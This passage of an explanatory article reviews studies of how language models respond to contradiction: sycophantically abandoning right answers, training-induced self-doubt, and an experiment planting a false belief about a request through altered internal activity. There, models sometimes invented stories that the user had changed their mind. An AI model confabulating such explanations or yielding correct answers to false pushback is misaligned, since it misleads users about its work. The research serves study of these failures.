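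Depending on how these features were combined, the note could do almost no harm or lead the model to get most questions wrong. The model got 7% of the questions wrong when the note was a hesitant bare claim from a participant, placed after the options. It got 90% wrong when the note was a confident claim from the organiser with a false argument, placed before the question. It is reasonable for the model to defer somewhat to the organiser, since whoever runs a test may have the answers. But even when a false argument came from a hesitant participant, the model got 21% to 48% of the questions wrong.

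### Whether the earlier answer is the model's own

In that experiment, the model read the note before answering. Ni's second experiment is closer to a real objection. It used 100 borderline questions, which the model had answered correctly in three to five of the seven trial runs. After the model answered each question, it was told in a new prompt that another participant had answered differently. Some prompts also included the model's first reasoning and answer, presented as its own or as another participant's.

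| Earlier answer in the prompt | Right answers abandoned: bare wrong claim | Right answers abandoned: false argument | Wrong answers corrected: bare right claim | Wrong answers corrected: true argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Shown as the model's own | 2% | 21% | 23% | 71% |
| Shown as another participant's | 1% | 16% | 45% | 80% |

Showing the model the earlier reasoning helped it keep right answers, whether the reasoning was attributed to the model itself or to someone else. Ni found no difference in this effect between the two attributions, though a difference of about 5 points is still possible. The model corrected more wrong answers when the reasoning was attributed to someone else, but there were too few wrong answers to draw a firm conclusion.

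Kumaran and colleagues attribute Gemma's tendency to keep its answers to a drive to stay consistent with its earlier choices. Ni's result suggests that a model may stick to an answer without regarding it as its own. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Gemma saw the letter it had chosen but no reasoning. Ni also tried showing only the answer, but the result is unclear because about a fifth of the replies hit the length limit when the prompt attributed the answer to another participant.

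Whether to show a model its earlier answer depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose someone contradicts all 100 of a model's answers with bare claims, and always names the right option when the model is wrong. If 80 of the answers are right and the model cannot see them, it abandons 22 of the right ones and corrects 16 of the 20 wrong ones, for a score of 74. If it can see them, it abandons 2 and corrects 5, for a score of 83. If only 50 of the first answers are right, the model scores 76 with its answers hidden and 61 with them in view. At these rates, showing the earlier answer helps when more than about 69% of the model's first answers are right. Attempts to reduce sycophancy involve a similar trade-off, since models that resist users more also resist good sources more.

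Arguments helped the model correct itself even when its own answer was in view. A true argument led it to correct 71% of its wrong answers, up from 23%, but a false one led it to abandon 21% of its right answers, up from 2%. A user who knows why an answer is wrong would therefore do better to explain the reason, since just saying "No, it's B" may achieve little.

### Models trained to doubt themselves

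Developers could also make doubt part of a model's character. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on 343 short reactions to everyday events, written as if by someone who believed they were incapable. They trained other versions on reactions to the same events, written as if by someone who believed they were capable, and compared the two on unrelated tasks.

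The "incapable" version of Llama 3.1 8B changed its answers after pushback more often than the "capable" version, by 37, 11 and 47 percentage points in three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. In Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, the difference was about zero. The effect in Llama was not specific to doubts about ability. Training it on reactions from someone who felt worthless or unlovable, rather than the opposite, also made it change its answers more often, by 19 to 37 points.

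When multiple-choice questions included the option "I don't know", the incapable versions of all three models also gave it 7 to 16 percentage points more probability than the capable versions did. The two versions scored about the same without that option, so the incapable versions did not know less.

This extra caution wasn't concentrated on the questions the models would get wrong, where it would be useful. On questions that both versions answered correctly without the "I don't know" option, the probability of choosing it was still 7 to 17 points higher in the incapable versions, about the same as the difference over all questions. Like a fixed notice, the training made the models more cautious but no better at telling which answers to doubt.

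Wu and colleagues also tried putting the belief in the prompt as a single sentence. Compared with a sentence expressing the opposite belief, it had these effects in four models:

| Behaviour | Effect of one sentence (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Answering "I don't know" | +2 to +9 |
| Stopping after hearing that an answer is wrong | +3 to +14 |
| Giving up on hard problems | +21 to +34 |

The sentence made every model give up on hard problems more than the training did. In Qwen3 8B, though, the first two effects were too small for the researchers to count them as reproducing the effects of training. The comparison was with a confident sentence, so some of the differences may reflect added confidence rather than added doubt. The researchers didn't test whether a sentence makes models change more answers after pushback, so it is unclear whether a prompt can reproduce training's large effect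 on Llama.

Telling a model that it is incapable is also different from giving it an accurate error rate. A model told that it gets 30% of similar questions wrong could use that rate to adjust its stated confidence or decide when to look something up. None of these experiments gave models this kind of information.

### Warnings about a planted belief

Doubting an answer helps only if checking it again can reveal the mistake. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, tested an extreme case in which the model had misread its task. Without changing the text of a request for a haiku, Ou altered models' internal activity as they read it, so that they acted as if the user had asked for a different topic. For example, a model asked for a haiku about a cellphone would write one about a quark.

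Ou then added one of three warnings to the request. Four models with 7 to 32 billion weights wrote 96 haikus under each condition, and the table shows the topics of these haikus.

| Warning | Planted topic only | Both topics | True topic only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| A sentence naming the true topic | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| An instruction to re-read the request | 77% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
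| "Something is off" | 80% | 10% | 4% | 5% |

The warnings made models more likely to cover both topics, but models hardly ever dropped the planted one. None of the three warnings mentioned a planted belief. In a smaller test, Ou tried direct warnings such as "you have been modified". These didn't bring back the true topic either, though some models counted syllables more carefully.

When Ou wrote the wrong topic into the text of the request instead of planting it, a sentence naming the right topic corrected the model in six of eight cases. When the topic was planted, 29% of one model's written reasoning after a warning explained the conflict with an invented story that the user had changed their mind or made a mistake.

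These results don't show how often a warning would correct an ordinary error, because the researcher deliberately altered the models' reading of the request. In Saadat and Nemzer's test, "Are you sure?" led Gemini to correct 23% of its wrong answers and Claude 14%. But a model can also misread a question without such interference. It may then misread the question again when it checks its answer, in which case self-checking won't reveal the mistake. Ou recommends outside checks for this reason. For example, anyone who compares the request for a cellphone haiku with a poem about quarks can see the mistake.
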